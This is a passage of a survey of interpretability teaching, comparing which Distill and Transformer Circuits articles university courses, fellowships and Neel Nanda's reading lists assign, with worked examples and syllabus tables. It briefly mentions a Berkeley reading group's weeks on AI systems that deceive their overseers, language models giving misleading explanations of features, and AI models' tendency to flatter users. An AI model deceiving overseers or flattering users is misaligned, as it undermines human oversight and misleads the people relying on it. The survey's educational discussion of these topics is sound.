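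*Multimodal Neurons* compares its Spider-Man neuron to cells in the human brain that seem to respond to one celebrity, whether in a photograph, a drawing or a written name. Sheridan Feucht thought the comparison a little odd, especially since one of the neuroscientists behind the original finding now doubts it. Feucht pointed out that CLIP, the model the article studies, learns to match images with captions, so it has to represent what pictures and words have in common. Feucht still found it surprising that a single neuron does this.

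Five days later the class discussed *Toy Models*. Bau (2024) begins *Geometry of Distributed Representations* with a much older debate over whether each neuron stands for one concept or, as Geoffrey Hinton and others argued in the 1980s, every neuron helps to represent many. Bau adds that most neuroscientists hold the second view. *Zoom In*, by contrast, treats neurons with several meanings as an obstacle to an otherwise promising research programme.

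Bau paired *Toy Models* with a paper by Park, Choe and Veitch from ICML 2024, a major machine learning conference. Both start from the puzzling finding that the directions of different features, even unrelated ones, are often not at right angles, although they would be if each neuron stood for one feature.

The explanation in *Toy Models* is overcrowding. The article measures how much of a dimension feature *i* has to itself, where *w* is the arrow that represents a feature:

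dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ ÷ Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

In the earlier example of three arrows at 120 degrees, each arrow has a product of 1 with itself and −½ with each of the others. Each feature therefore has 1 ÷ (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ of a dimension, and the three together fill the two dimensions exactly.

Park and colleagues propose that the directions may be at right angles after all if angles are measured differently. They replace the ordinary product of two arrows, u · v, with

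uᵀC⁻¹v

where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors that the model uses to choose its output words. The matrix describes how those vectors vary together.

A small example shows what the correction can do. Let u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart and have an ordinary product of 1. Suppose that every word vector is a mixture of u and v, in independent amounts that each have a variance of 1. Then

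C = uuᵀ + vvᵀ = [2 1; 1 1] and C⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2]

The corrected product is (1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 0, so u and v now count as perpendicular.

The correction could not make all three arrows in the first example perpendicular to each other, because a plane has room for only two mutually perpendicular directions, however one measures angles. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since features may look skewed because people measure them badly and may also outnumber the dimensions. Bau asked the students whether the two viewpoints contradict each other. BlueDot's participants could not make a similar comparison from their core list, where *Toy Models* was the only account of superposition's geometry.

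### A favourite that fellowships left optional

University seminars regularly assign *A Mathematical Framework*, which is at most optional reading in the fellowships. Bau's class read it in October 2024 alongside a newer primer. At Saarland University in Germany, it was the first research article students presented in summer 2025, together with a paper on a programming language for describing transformers.

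Xinting Huang's 2025 course at Saarland University required only certain sections of *A Mathematical Framework* and, four weeks later, of *Towards Monosemanticity*. Huang explained that some papers were very long and took more time to understand and present. *Scaling Monosemanticity* was optional. Every student had to submit a question about the week's readings by Friday noon, which Huang graded from 0 for no question to 2 for an insightful one. These questions counted for 40 per cent of the mark for students taking the smaller version of the course.

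Eli Grigsby, a mathematician at Boston College, listed four Thread articles for an autumn 2024 course on the geometry of deep learning, held partly at Harvard. Grigsby also recorded "what we actually did", so this is one of the few courses where the list can be compared with the teaching. The class followed *A Mathematical Framework* in week 4, covered a mathematical presentation of the superposition hypothesis in week 5, and had moved on to symmetries in the parameters of neural networks by week 6. Neither *Towards Monosemanticity* nor *Scaling Monosemanticity* appears in the record.

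The material from week 4 shows why the framework suits mathematicians. Write a model's activations as a table X with one row for each position in the text. If the attention pattern is fixed, an attention head multiplies X on the left by a matrix A, which determines the positions it reads from, and on the right by a matrix W, which determines what it copies. Two heads in succession give

A₂(A₁XW₁)W₂ = (A₂A₁)X(W₁W₂)

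Composing two attention heads gives a term with the same form as a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a *virtual attention head*. For example, if both heads read from the previous position, A₂A₁ reads from two positions back. The step requires only that matrix multiplication is associative, which Grigsby's students would already have known.

*A Mathematical Framework* is a stranger choice for a four-week project course in Amsterdam, *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models* (Carcassi, 2025). The course requires some Python but no technical knowledge of language models, and aims for students to apply existing tools without understanding them in detail. Yet the article is the only starting point on the course page for students who want to begin early. Once the course begins, students present papers, which they can choose from a list of foundational ones. They then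 use the tools on a small model of a simple environment, such as a maze.

### What other seminars use instead

In *Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a course at Tel Aviv University, Geva and Gottesman (2025) assign two main papers a week. None of the 22 main papers comes from Distill or the Thread, though *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* is a "bonus" paper in week 4. Students learn about several of the Thread's subjects from other authors. They read about sparse autoencoders in a paper that appeared at about the same time as *Towards Monosemanticity*, and about induction heads in a 2024 study of how they form during training. Mor Geva co-authored several of the main papers.

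In Bau's newest course, also at Northeastern, doctoral students from other fields work with computer scientists on concepts from outside computer science, such as legal precedent or musical harmony. The spring 2026 schedule listed a reading called "Superposition" in week 2 (Northeastern University, 2026), probably *Toy Models*. Readings for the week on circuits included the study of how GPT-2 Small identifies who receives something, a method for finding circuits automatically, and a paper on faithfulness.

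The course introduces the field through experiments in which researchers change a network and observe the effect. *Week 0* begins with a network that generates pictures of bedrooms. Bau and colleagues marked the pixels lit by a lamp in one picture. They then regenerated the picture about 9,000 times, each time with a different neuron set to zero, and ranked the neurons by their effect on those pixels. The top-ranked neuron also switched lights on and off in many other bedrooms. In the next example, researchers showed a language model a few pairs of opposites and copied a pattern of its activation into a different context, "The word 'fast' means". The model continued with "slow".

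*Zoom In* also reports an intervention, a curve detector with hand-set weights, but most of its argument is based on examining neurons and the weights between them. Students who start with *Week 0* learn to ask first what happens when they change something.

Stanford's CS 221M also emphasises causal methods. The course received more than 200 applications for its first offering, far more than expected (Stanford University, 2026). Students worked through notebooks for five weeks and then heard guest speakers, including Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Neel Nanda. The schedule lists readings for only one session, and none are from Distill or Transformer Circuits.

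According to Stanford University's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus*, three-quarters of the grade depended on re-creating a key figure from a published paper and explaining it clearly enough for another student to follow. Some students may have chosen a figure from a Thread article. Anyone who missed a guest lecture had to write 200 words about a paper by the speaker, which could also have been a Thread article.

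The causal methods taught at Stanford include *causal abstraction*, which says that a network carries out a given algorithm only if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it adds the first two and then adds the third. To test this, a researcher can run the network on 4, 5 and 6, save the activations that supposedly hold the first sum, 9, and then swap them in while running the network on 1, 2 and 3. If the explanation is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. Saarland's students also read about such swaps, a week before they read *Towards Monosemanticity*.

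The University of Maryland's seminar *CMSC848R* (2025) spent two classes on superposition and sparse autoencoders and one on circuits, but its public schedule lists only topics. It is also unclear what a seminar on mechanistic interpretability at the University of Utah assigns.

### A reading group on AI safety at Berkeley

It is unclear what the general AI safety courses at Harvard, Stanford and Toronto assign on interpretability. The course at the École normale supérieure that led to the EffiSciences textbook covered *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In*, but it drew on AGI Safety Fundamentals, so their inclusion was not an independent choice.

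UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), a graduate reading group, is the best-documented faculty-led programme focused on safety. The statistician Will Fithian organised it with the philosopher Wes Holliday and a doctoral student in statistics. Some participants could earn course credit by attending regularly and completing a group project.

*Zoom In* was the only reading in week 3, and Fithian's syllabus calls it the "canonical introduction" to mechanistic interpretability. In week 4, participants read two essays in which Nanda questions the field's most ambitious goals. *Towards Monosemanticity* came in week 12 and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* in week 13.

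Participants spent the two weeks before reading *Towards Monosemanticity* on causal scrubbing (Redwood's method of testing explanations) and causal abstraction. They therefore knew how an explanation of a network can fail before they read Anthropic's most ambitious ones.

The UC Berkeley course aimed to teach participants to recognise when interpretability evidence is "strong, weak, or misleading", which takes more than restating the claims in *Zoom In*. Its last two weeks covered AI systems that deceive their overseers and included a study in which language models produce misleading explanations of a network's features.

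### The syllabuses compared

The table lists what interpretability seminars and the Berkeley group assigned from Distill and Transformer Circuits. "Main" means the text was part of the ordinary reading for the session.

| Course | Term | Articles | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT practicum | January 2020 | Sturmfels on attribution (almost certainly the Distill article) | Session 2 of 7 | Main |
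| | | *Feature Visualization* | Session 3 | Optional |
| Harvard University | Spring 2023 | *Zoom In*, essay on interpretable bases | Week 11 of 13 | Main |
| Northeastern, Bau's seminar | Autumn 2024 | *Multimodal Neurons*, *Toy Models*, *A Mathematical Framework* | 12 and 17 September, 4 October | Main |
| Grigsby, Boston College and Harvard | Autumn 2024 | *A Mathematical Framework*, *Toy Models* | Weeks 4 and 5 | Taught in class |
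| | | *Towards Monosemanticity*, *Scaling Monosemanticity* | – | Listed as references |
| Saarland University | Summer 2025 | *A Mathematical Framework*, *Towards Monosemanticity* | 5 May, 2 June | Main, selected sections |
| | | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | 2 June | Optional |
| Stanford University, Applied Physics 293 | Copy of November 2025 | Circuits thread and seven Thread articles | No weeks given | Not stated |
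| Geva and Gottesman, Tel Aviv | October 2025 to January 2026 | *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* | Week 4 of 13 | Bonus |
| Carcassi, Amsterdam | January 2026 | *A Mathematical Framework* | Before the course | Suggested |
| Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026) | Spring 2026 | *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, probably *Scaling Monosemanticity* | 26 and 28 January | Main |
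| | | Probably *Zoom In* | 2 February | Bonus |
| Northeastern University, Bau's newest course | Spring 2026 | Probably *Toy Models* | Week 2 | Main |
| UC Berkeley | Spring 2026 | *Zoom In*, *Towards Monosemanticity*, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | Weeks 3, 12 and 13 | Main |
| Stanford University, CS 221M | Spring 2026 | None listed | – | – |

Two of the articles in Byron Wallace's course, Actionable Interpretability, are identified here from short titles. "Extracting interpretable features" matches the subtitle of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), and "Intro to Circuits" is close to the subtitle of *Zoom In*.

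Distill and Transformer Circuits articles make up a small share of the main readings in these courses: 2 of 49 at Harvard, 2 of 21 at Saarland, 2 of 38 in Wallace's course and 3 of 19 at Berkeley. By comparison, they made up 3 of the 5 core readings in Ngo's interpretability week in late 2022.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because a course that lasts a whole term needs many more texts than a single week does. A fairer comparison looks at the session in which each course introduces circuits. Harvard and Berkeley, which both cover a wide range of methods, gave circuits one introductory session and assigned *Zoom In*, much as the fellowships did. The courses devoted mainly to language models (Tel Aviv, Saarland and Northeastern's two from 2026) used studies of language models instead. This suggests that *Zoom In* is still assigned where an instructor wants one general introduction,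 although two courses are too few to establish a pattern.

The courses differ more clearly in what they assign alongside the articles. Ngo's core readings included no test of the circuits hypothesis. For the session on circuits, Wallace assigned a paper that applies statistical tests to the hypothesis as a main reading and *Zoom In* as the bonus, so students could evaluate the hypothesis without reading its best-known statement.

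Stanford University's Applied Physics 293 has the widest selection. Its reading list begins with neuroscience and the question of whether bigger models of the brain bring more understanding. The Thread articles appear in sections on transformers, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery. Other sections cover feature attribution, influential training data and the computational difficulty of finding explanations. The list doesn't divide the readings by week or set priorities, so it is unclear how much the instructor, Surya Ganguli, expected students to read.

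### General machine learning courses

General courses could teach Distill's subjects without using its articles, even while Distill was active. The computer vision course CS231n at Stanford University (2021) included a lecture on feature visualization, adversarial examples and style transfer, with links to DeepDream and two style-transfer programs. The page is presented as the spring 2021 syllabus, but its dates and weekdays match 2020, so the schedule is probably left over from the previous year.

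Northeastern University's *CS 7150* (2021), a general deep learning course taught by Paul Hand, used Erhan's 2009 paper and another early study of what image networks detect. In a later class, students read the LIME paper and watched one of its authors explain it. Protopapas's *AC295 Advanced Practical Data Science*, at Harvard in autumn 2020, covered saliency maps and then how to implement feature visualization. It is unclear whether students used Distill's article for this.

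Bau's own general courses assign nothing from either venue. The mechanistic interpretability class in Northeastern University's *Syllabus for CS 7150 Spring 2025* (2025) used the ROME paper. Students in Northeastern University's *Practical Deep Networks* (2024) worked through a notebook on function vectors, the method behind the "fast" and "slow" example. Both methods come from Bau's group, and one of the teaching assistants, Eric Todd, had led the research on function vectors. The 2024 course also had a class on the lab's research, and the 2025 course had guest classes on in-context learning and model editing that used the group's papers. In both courses, Bau used the few classes on interpretability mainly for the group's own work. The 2024 seminar also assigned the Thread's articles.

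Students may also hear about the articles without reading them. Early in the Thread's history, a guest speaker presented its work on attention heads to a Stanford seminar in the talk *Transformer Circuits, Induction Heads, In-Context Learning*. In a course on large language models, Zhong (2026) shows a timeline that labels 2020 "The Zoom In", followed by "The Circuit Era" and then superposition and sparse autoencoders. For 2017 to 2019, the timeline includes probes and pictures of attention heads but not Distill's earlier work on images. Zhong notes that mechanistic interpretability becomes difficult as models grow, although many of its viewpoints remain relevant.

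### Assigning work without peer review

Distill's editors could reject a submission, but Thread articles don't need approval from a journal or conference. Instructors seldom comment on this in their course materials. The clearest remark is an aside by Bau, who thought students might wonder why *Toy Models* was a blog post and explained that Olah had for years been "a big advocate" of publishing outside traditional peer review.

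Bau did not treat the article as less reliable for that reason. If anything, Bau was more critical in the chapter of the conference paper by Park and colleagues, and suspected that its proofs had gaps in their assumptions. Students then had to say which parts of each paper's presentation and reasoning convinced them. In the session on *A Mathematical Framework*, Loftus and colleagues likewise asked about style and clarity but not about review.

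In many sessions of his course at Northeastern University, Wallace had one student summarise the readings, "Reviewer 1" present their strengths and "Reviewer 2" criticise them. Students took the same roles for conference papers, so the Thread was not singled out for extra scrutiny.

The second paper gave Reviewer 2 some help. Wallace paired the article that is probably *Scaling Monosemanticity* with a study showing that sparse autoencoders can also "interpret" transformers with random weights. Such models have learned nothing from data, so if the method still finds features in them that people can make sense of, finding such features in a trained model is not enough to show what it has learned. Saarland University listed the same study as optional material for its session on *Towards Monosemanticity*. These students could make a comparison that a journal reviewer might have requested before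 publication.

Some instructors may prefer peer-reviewed papers, which would explain why Tel Aviv's main readings include none from the Thread. It can't be a strict rule at most of these universities, though. Saarland and Northeastern both assigned the "logit lens", a method for reading a model's intermediate predictions that first appeared as a forum post. Berkeley's participants read Nanda's essays and the original account of causal scrubbing on the Alignment Forum. Length is a more common practical problem. Conference papers have page limits and Thread articles don't, and Huang had to select sections before students could present the articles in class.

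Readers who publicly criticize an article after publication can also do part of a reviewer's job. Stanford University's list has two forum posts directly below *A Mathematical Framework* that correct or clarify it. One is about *skip-trigrams*, rules of the form "if this word appeared earlier and that word is the current one, a third becomes more likely". Elhage and colleagues use such rules to describe transformers with one layer of attention, but the post argues that these transformers are not equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the influence of one earlier word depends on which other words are present, and a fixed list of three-word rules leaves this out.

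## What do researchers tell newcomers to read first?

Many people who study interpretability on their own, without an organiser to choose each week's reading, start from Neel Nanda's annotated lists. Course reading lists usually only name the chosen articles, but Nanda also explains which parts to study, which to skim and what to doubt.

### The lists of 2022 and 2024

In October 2022, Nanda sorted the literature into four levels of priority in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* and put *Zoom In* first. He advised people to read all of it closely to learn its way of thinking about networks, rather than to be convinced by it. He called its claims "definitely not obviously true" and suggested that readers imagine what evidence could settle them. Ngo was asking his course participants to do much the same at about that time.

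The sequel, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, came out in July 2024. It is organized by topic instead of priority and no longer includes *Zoom In*. It opens with *A Mathematical Framework*, the only entry under "Foundational Work", then covers superposition, sparse autoencoders and activation patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes).

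| Article | Venue | 2022 list | 2024 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In* | Distill | First priority | – |
| Two articles on curve detectors | Distill | Second | – |
| *Feature Visualization* | Distill | Third | – |
| Rest of the Circuits thread | Distill | Third | – |
| *Multimodal Neurons* | Distill | Third | Bonus |
| *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* | Distill | Fourth | – |
| *A Mathematical Framework* | Thread | First | Foundational work |
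| *Toy Models of Superposition* | Thread | First or second, depending on the copy | First entry on superposition |
| *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* | Thread | Second | Bonus |
| Olah's essay on interpretable bases | Thread | Second | – |
| *Softmax Linear Units* | Thread | Third | Bonus |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | Thread | Not yet published | First entry on sparse autoencoders |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Thread | Not yet published | Under sparse autoencoders |

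*Multimodal Neurons* is the only Distill article left on Nanda's list, as the last entry in the bonus section. Nanda kept his 2022 comments on it, including that it is "very cool and worth skimming" but not a high priority. The 2022 list covered Distill so widely that its lowest level included "Everything else Chris Olah has ever written".

The copy of the 2022 list on Nanda's website has *Toy Models* in the first priority, but forum copies have it in the second. He probably moved it up later, because he kept editing the website copy. He begins a note there by saying that six months have passed since he wrote the list, but then recommends *Towards Monosemanticity*, which came out a year after the list. He wanted to add that article to the first priority too.

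He wrote the 2024 list for people with limited time who want to catch up with current research, so he favoured recent papers, and he admitted to recommending a lot of his own work. He co-wrote *A Mathematical Framework*, though he doesn't mention this in its entry. But he moved *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, which he also co-wrote, down to the bonus section because he thought nothing important had properly built on it and *A Mathematical Framework* had already introduced its central idea.

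Other researchers still thought of Distill as a place to start. The literature review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (April 2024) says that the most accessible introductions are scattered across blogs and lists. It gives seven examples, two of which are almost certainly *Zoom In* and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Although the review covers the whole field, Olah or Nanda is the first author of six of the seven.

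### What to study and what to skip

Few people finish the Thread's longest articles in one sitting. Nanda's advice on how to read them is more specific than most courses':

| Article | Study closely | Skim or skip |
|---|---|---|
| *A Mathematical Framework* | The overview, skip-trigrams and induction heads | Eigenvalues and tensor products |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | The "strategic picture" and the first two sections | The rest, including geometry and learning dynamics |
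| *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* | Key concepts, and the first and fourth arguments | Most of the detailed evidence |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | All of it | – |

In *A Mathematical Framework*, Nanda thinks eigenvalues and tensor products have "the worst effort per unit insight". Elhage and colleagues use eigenvalues mainly to summarise whether a head copies. Suppose a vocabulary has two words, "cat" and "dog". If attending to either word makes that same word more likely to come next, the table of effects is

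[1 0; 0 1], with eigenvalues 1 and 1.

If attending to "cat" makes "dog" more likely and the other way round, the table is

[0 1; 1 0], with eigenvalues 1 and −1.

Positive eigenvalues suggest that a head is copying. Checking the eigenvalues is useful for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, when the table is too large to inspect in full, but a beginner can understand what a copying head does without this check.

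The part on attention heads is harder to do without. Where a head attends is separate from what effect the attended token has, which causes what Nanda calls skip-trigram "bugs". For example, a head may have learned that "mind" follows "keep … in" and that "bay" follows "keep … at". In both cases it attends to "keep", which raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", so the head also makes "keep … in bay" more likely.

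Nanda recommends a shorter excerpt from *Toy Models* than Ngo and some student groups assigned. He finds the geometry very interesting but considers it a distraction, since it may not apply to real models. Bau's students at Northeastern, however, spent part of a class on the geometry.

*Towards Monosemanticity* is the only article in the Thread that Nanda's 2024 list recommends reading in full. One weakness, according to Nanda, is that it studies a one-layer model. The features in that model feed directly into the scores for the next token, so it is not very surprising that they are directions. He thinks, though, that later research showed the results hold in bigger models.

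Nanda also warns against a common misreading of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Anthropic released a demonstration called Golden Gate Claude, in which researchers turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge regardless of topic. Many people concluded that steering a model requires a sparse autoencoder. He says the article shows only that the features have real effects on the model's behaviour. Simpler methods, or just a different prompt, may steer it as well or better.

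Nanda recommends ARENA's coding tutorials over papers for learning to use techniques such as sparse autoencoders and activation patching. He also thinks reading the summaries in his list may be about as useful as skimming the papers, so some readers have probably relied on the summaries and opened few of the articles.

Nanda also wants newcomers to learn from mistakes, so he includes a section called "Paper Back-and-Forths" that pairs influential papers with the research that found their flaws. One of these papers presents ROME, a method for editing facts in a model, and was core reading in Ngo's 2022 course and BlueDot's 2023 version. In its best-known example, researchers edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Nanda asks readers to find the problem and gives his answer in a simple cipher so they don't read it by accident.

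He answers that ROME inserts a fact without deleting the old one. The new fact can override the old one, so an edit can succeed in a layer where the model never stored the original. The new fact can also be too strong. After a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, an edited model may generate the claim that Barack Obama was born in Rome. Another study compared the layers that were easiest to edit with the layers where patching had an effect, and found no relationship between the two. Neither course's core list included any of these criticisms.

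### The objection to skip-trigrams

In a comment under the Alignment Forum copy of Nanda's 2024 list, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research objected that the article Nanda kept at the top makes a false mathematical claim. Elhage and colleagues had written in the article that a one-layer transformer with only attention heads is an ensemble of bigrams (rules about which token follows which) and skip-trigrams, and that researchers can read both directly from the weights.

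The counterexample in *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams* is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. A model is given the first three letters and has to predict the last. No earlier letter helps by itself, because strings containing A, B, C or D each end in T half the time and F half the time.

Adding up skip-trigrams doesn't help either. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the amounts by which each letter favours T over F when the current letter is Q. A negative amount favours F. To get all four strings right, the amounts must satisfy

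*a* + *c* > 0 and *b* + *d* > 0, but *a* + *d* < 0 and *b* + *c* < 0.

The first two conditions together require *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* to be positive, and the last two require it to be negative, so no set of skip-trigrams can meet all four conditions. A general preference for T or F after Q would add the same amount to every case, so it wouldn't remove the contradiction.

A single layer with two attention heads can solve it, because a head has a fixed amount of attention to share out:

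| Text so far | First head | Second head | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C Q | Attends to C, favours T | Attends to A, adds nothing | T |
| A D Q | Attends to D, favours F | Attends to A, adds nothing | F |
| B C Q | Attends to B, adds nothing | Attends to C, favours F | F |
| B D Q | Attends to B, adds nothing | Attends to D, favours T | T |

The first head attends much more strongly to B than to other tokens, so B switches it off by taking all its attention. A does the same to the second head. Someone reading skip-trigrams from the weights would find two equally strong rules, one by which C favours T and one by which C favours F. They might conclude that C has no effect, although the model can't solve the task without it.

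Something similar could happen in a real language model. The post imagines a head that suggests related nouns in news articles. In a file of Python code, the head might attend to the programming keywords and add nothing. A table of its skip-trigrams would not show this.

Elhage and colleagues had mentioned in a footnote that attention depends on all the earlier tokens. Replying to the post, a co-author of their article described the example as competition between skip-trigrams, and compared it to proteins that block each other from binding. The co-author had known that skip-trigrams compete but hadn't realised that this could produce such behaviour, and promised to add a link to the example in the article. The reply supports using skip-trigrams to describe attention heads, but not the stronger claim that a list of them fully describes the model.

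How much this matters in practice is less certain. Participants in Redwood's REMIX programme found that skip-trigrams and bigrams describe a trained one-layer model "somewhat but not excellently". A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* speculated that the skip-trigram picture had also misled later research on whether attention heads can share several tasks.

### How much do induction heads explain?

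Shlegeris's other complaint was that many people think the evidence about induction heads is stronger than it is. One reason may be that the term has two meanings. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, by someone who had spent six months on interpretability research at Redwood, separates them:

- In *A Mathematical Framework*, the mechanism defines an induction head: it works together with a previous-token head.
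- In *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, researchers identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. They score whether a head attends to the right place and whether it makes the right token more likely.

A head can pass the behavioural test without using the simple mechanism. Random text has no grammar or meaning, so a head that does something more complicated in ordinary text may fall back on copying because nothing else works. In GPT-2 Small, for example, four heads score in the top tenth on both behavioural measures and belong to the circuit that identifies who receives something in a sentence. Two of them move names to the output and the other two feed information to later heads, but their scores on random text would not show this difference.

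ARENA's compulsory exercise uses repeated random tokens too, so participants who only run that test have identified induction heads by behaviour.

The textbook mechanism is incomplete even in two-layer models. Redwood found in its tests that induction heads use many more paths through the network than the one in *A Mathematical Framework*, though that path is still probably the best short description of what they do. The co-author who defended skip-trigrams had looked informally at many induction heads and believed that most of them mainly do induction. But the co-author also admitted that the team had misunderstood the particular heads in its two-layer models because of a bug in its code.

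Nanda's reading advice could make the problem slightly worse. Someone who skips "all the rigour", as he suggests, could easily miss that Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models but mostly correlations for larger models. But he does recommend the fourth argument, which describes heads that translate or recognise abstract patterns, so readers of that part should at least realise that these heads do more than copy repeated text.

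Nanda accepted the criticism of *A Mathematical Framework* and agreed that nobody should recommend it blindly, but said he recommends it because it helps people think about the parts of a transformer, "even if it somewhat overclaims". Shlegeris thought the idealised induction head was worth thinking through, but said it "isn't much of what those heads are actually doing". Nanda then added a caveat to the list, with links to the critiques.

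The dispute doesn't affect another of the article's lessons, that a one-layer model can't easily do induction. Nanda tells readers to make sure they understand why. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a version of this lesson, showing that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do the task.

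### A month of basics

Nanda has also written guides to becoming a researcher, which put less emphasis on papers. In an early one, *Concrete steps to get started in transformer mechanistic interpretability*, he advises people to spend at least a third of their time writing code. He suggests *Zoom In*, his own explainer and an overview by Olah as introductions for anyone who has no idea what the field is.

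In September 2025 Nanda published a stricter plan. It gives newcomers at most a month to learn the basics, then two to four weeks for throwaway projects of one to five days each, before they move on to research in sprints of a week or two. He thinks reading papers for months before writing any code is a common mistake, especially among academics.

During the first month, he wants people to build a simple transformer and learn four techniques well enough to program them:

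- activation patching
- linear probes
- using, but not training, sparse autoencoders
- finding the examples that activate part of a model most strongly

*Feature Visualization* tried to improve on the last of these with generated images, but that method doesn't transfer well to language models, where examples can also mislead. Both of Nanda's lists include a study of the language model BERT in which the same neuron seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each dataset.

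*A Mathematical Framework* is the only article from either venue that the guide names in its plan for the first month. Nanda no longer just tells people to read it, but suggests they give it to an AI model and ask for exercises that test their intuitions about transformers. For other papers, the guide tells readers to skim the summaries in the 2024 list and choose a few to explore further. It also tells them to read at least one paper of their choice carefully from beginning to end. A newcomer could therefore follow the whole plan without opening *Toy Models* or anything from Distill.

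Nanda's readers may not have a discussion group to catch the AI's mistakes, as BlueDot's participants did when they used AI models. He recommends asking the AI for supporting quotations and checking its answers with a second model, though he admits he often doesn't bother. He also suggests that readers explain each paper to the AI in their own words and ask for criticism. Because AI models tend to flatter, he advises readers to pretend that somebody else wrote the explanation.

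About a year and a half after publishing his 2024 list, Nanda wrote that it "direly needs an update" because the research and his own opinions had both changed, but he was too busy to write one. He estimated that the list had taken him five to ten hours to write, was pleased with how many people had used it, and wished that more experienced researchers would make such lists.

*A Mathematical Framework* is still a hard place to start. Nanda advises learning to program a transformer before reading it. One learner who followed his 2025 guide put the article before the programming exercise, and noted that it was too complicated for now.

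## Why were some articles dropped?

Course designers have rarely explained why they dropped a particular article. BlueDot's team published more about its revisions than most, and the closest it came to giving a reason was difficulty. The other explanations are inferences from what organisers dropped, when they dropped it and what they assigned instead.

### What BlueDot gave as reasons

In July 2024, Jones responded to complaints about the workload of BlueDot's alignment course by saying that the team had removed core readings from heavy sessions and was looking for resources that were "faster to read". The removed readings can't have included the three research articles on interpretability, which apparently all stayed core in the round that began in June. After that round, BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 retro* listed the accessibility of the interpretability session among the main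 things to improve. In the next surviving version of the course, *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity* are optional. Their difficulty is therefore a likely reason for the change, though BlueDot never said so.

BlueDot Impact also considered whether the rest of the course depended on a reading. In June 2024, it made some machine learning texts optional because participants could follow the later sessions without them. It later considered dropping the AI control session, partly because no other session built on it. The rest of the course probably didn't depend on *Toy Models* either.

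BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* gives a different reason for the 2025 redesign: OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, convinced the team that its courses were not comprehensive enough. The team interviewed more than 50 experts about questions such as how soon AI would pose major risks and how much evidence governments would need before acting. It then planned new courses around five layers of defence, from preventing the training of dangerous models to helping society adapt. Interpretability is an example in the "detect" layer, along with capability evaluations and model auditing.

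This helps explain why the Technical AI Safety course assigns readings on probes and auditing, but the plan doesn't list any reading that BlueDot meant to drop. The course was also new, so its designers didn't have to decide to remove *Zoom In*, only to choose something else.

Three of the possible explanations predict different removals. The table shows whether each would lead one to expect BlueDot to drop the article.

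| Article | What BlueDot did | Research moved to language models | Too long or hard | An explainer replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* | Made it optional in 2023, later removed it | Yes | No | No |
| Olah's essay on interpretable bases | Removed it by 2023 | No | No | No |
| *Zoom In* | Kept it as core until the new course | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | Made it core in 2023, later optional | No | Yes | Partly |
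| *Towards Monosemanticity* | Made it core in 2024, later optional | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the three explanations fits Olah's essay, which took only ten minutes to read and was not specifically about images. BlueDot may have dropped it to make time for *Toy Models*, which became core reading in the same year.

### From image models to language models

The shift in research to language models does not seem to explain why organisers dropped some articles, since Distill's should then have gone first. *Zoom In*, a Distill article whose examples come from an image classifier, stayed on BlueDot's core list longer than both Thread articles. The removal of *Feature Visualization*, which uses the same classifier, seems to fit the explanation, but Ngo had added it to the core readings only in 2022, after the Thread had published its first articles on transformers.

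*Zoom In* probably stayed on reading lists because its three claims are about neural networks in general. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* still begins its account of the field with these claims, which it calls speculative but also foundational. A course still has to explain what features and circuits are, even if it leaves out InceptionV1's curve detectors.

*Feature Visualization*, by contrast, teaches a method that has its own problems. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) object in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the generated pictures are often too abstract to match with a human concept unless somebody has picked the best ones. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) calls such pictures pretty but asks whether they are useful or reliable. Organisers might therefore have dropped the article even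 if researchers had kept working on image models.

### Too long or too hard

Courses had little time for long articles. In four other units of its 2023 course, BlueDot Impact allowed 85 to 110 minutes for all the readings. Ngo estimated that *A Mathematical Framework* would take 90 minutes by itself, which probably helps explain why it never became core reading.

Technical AI Safety allows even less time. The first half of its interpretability unit is 35 minutes in total, which is what Ngo had estimated for *Zoom In* alone.

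Participants' accounts suggest that the teaching format made the articles harder. Some participants BlueDot Impact interviewed in 2024 found pair work less helpful for very technical ideas, because neither person might know the right answer. The March session plan had relied on pairs to explain circuits and superposition. Interviewees also worried about feeling "dumb" when they didn't understand a text, and were relieved when others in their group admitted to struggling.

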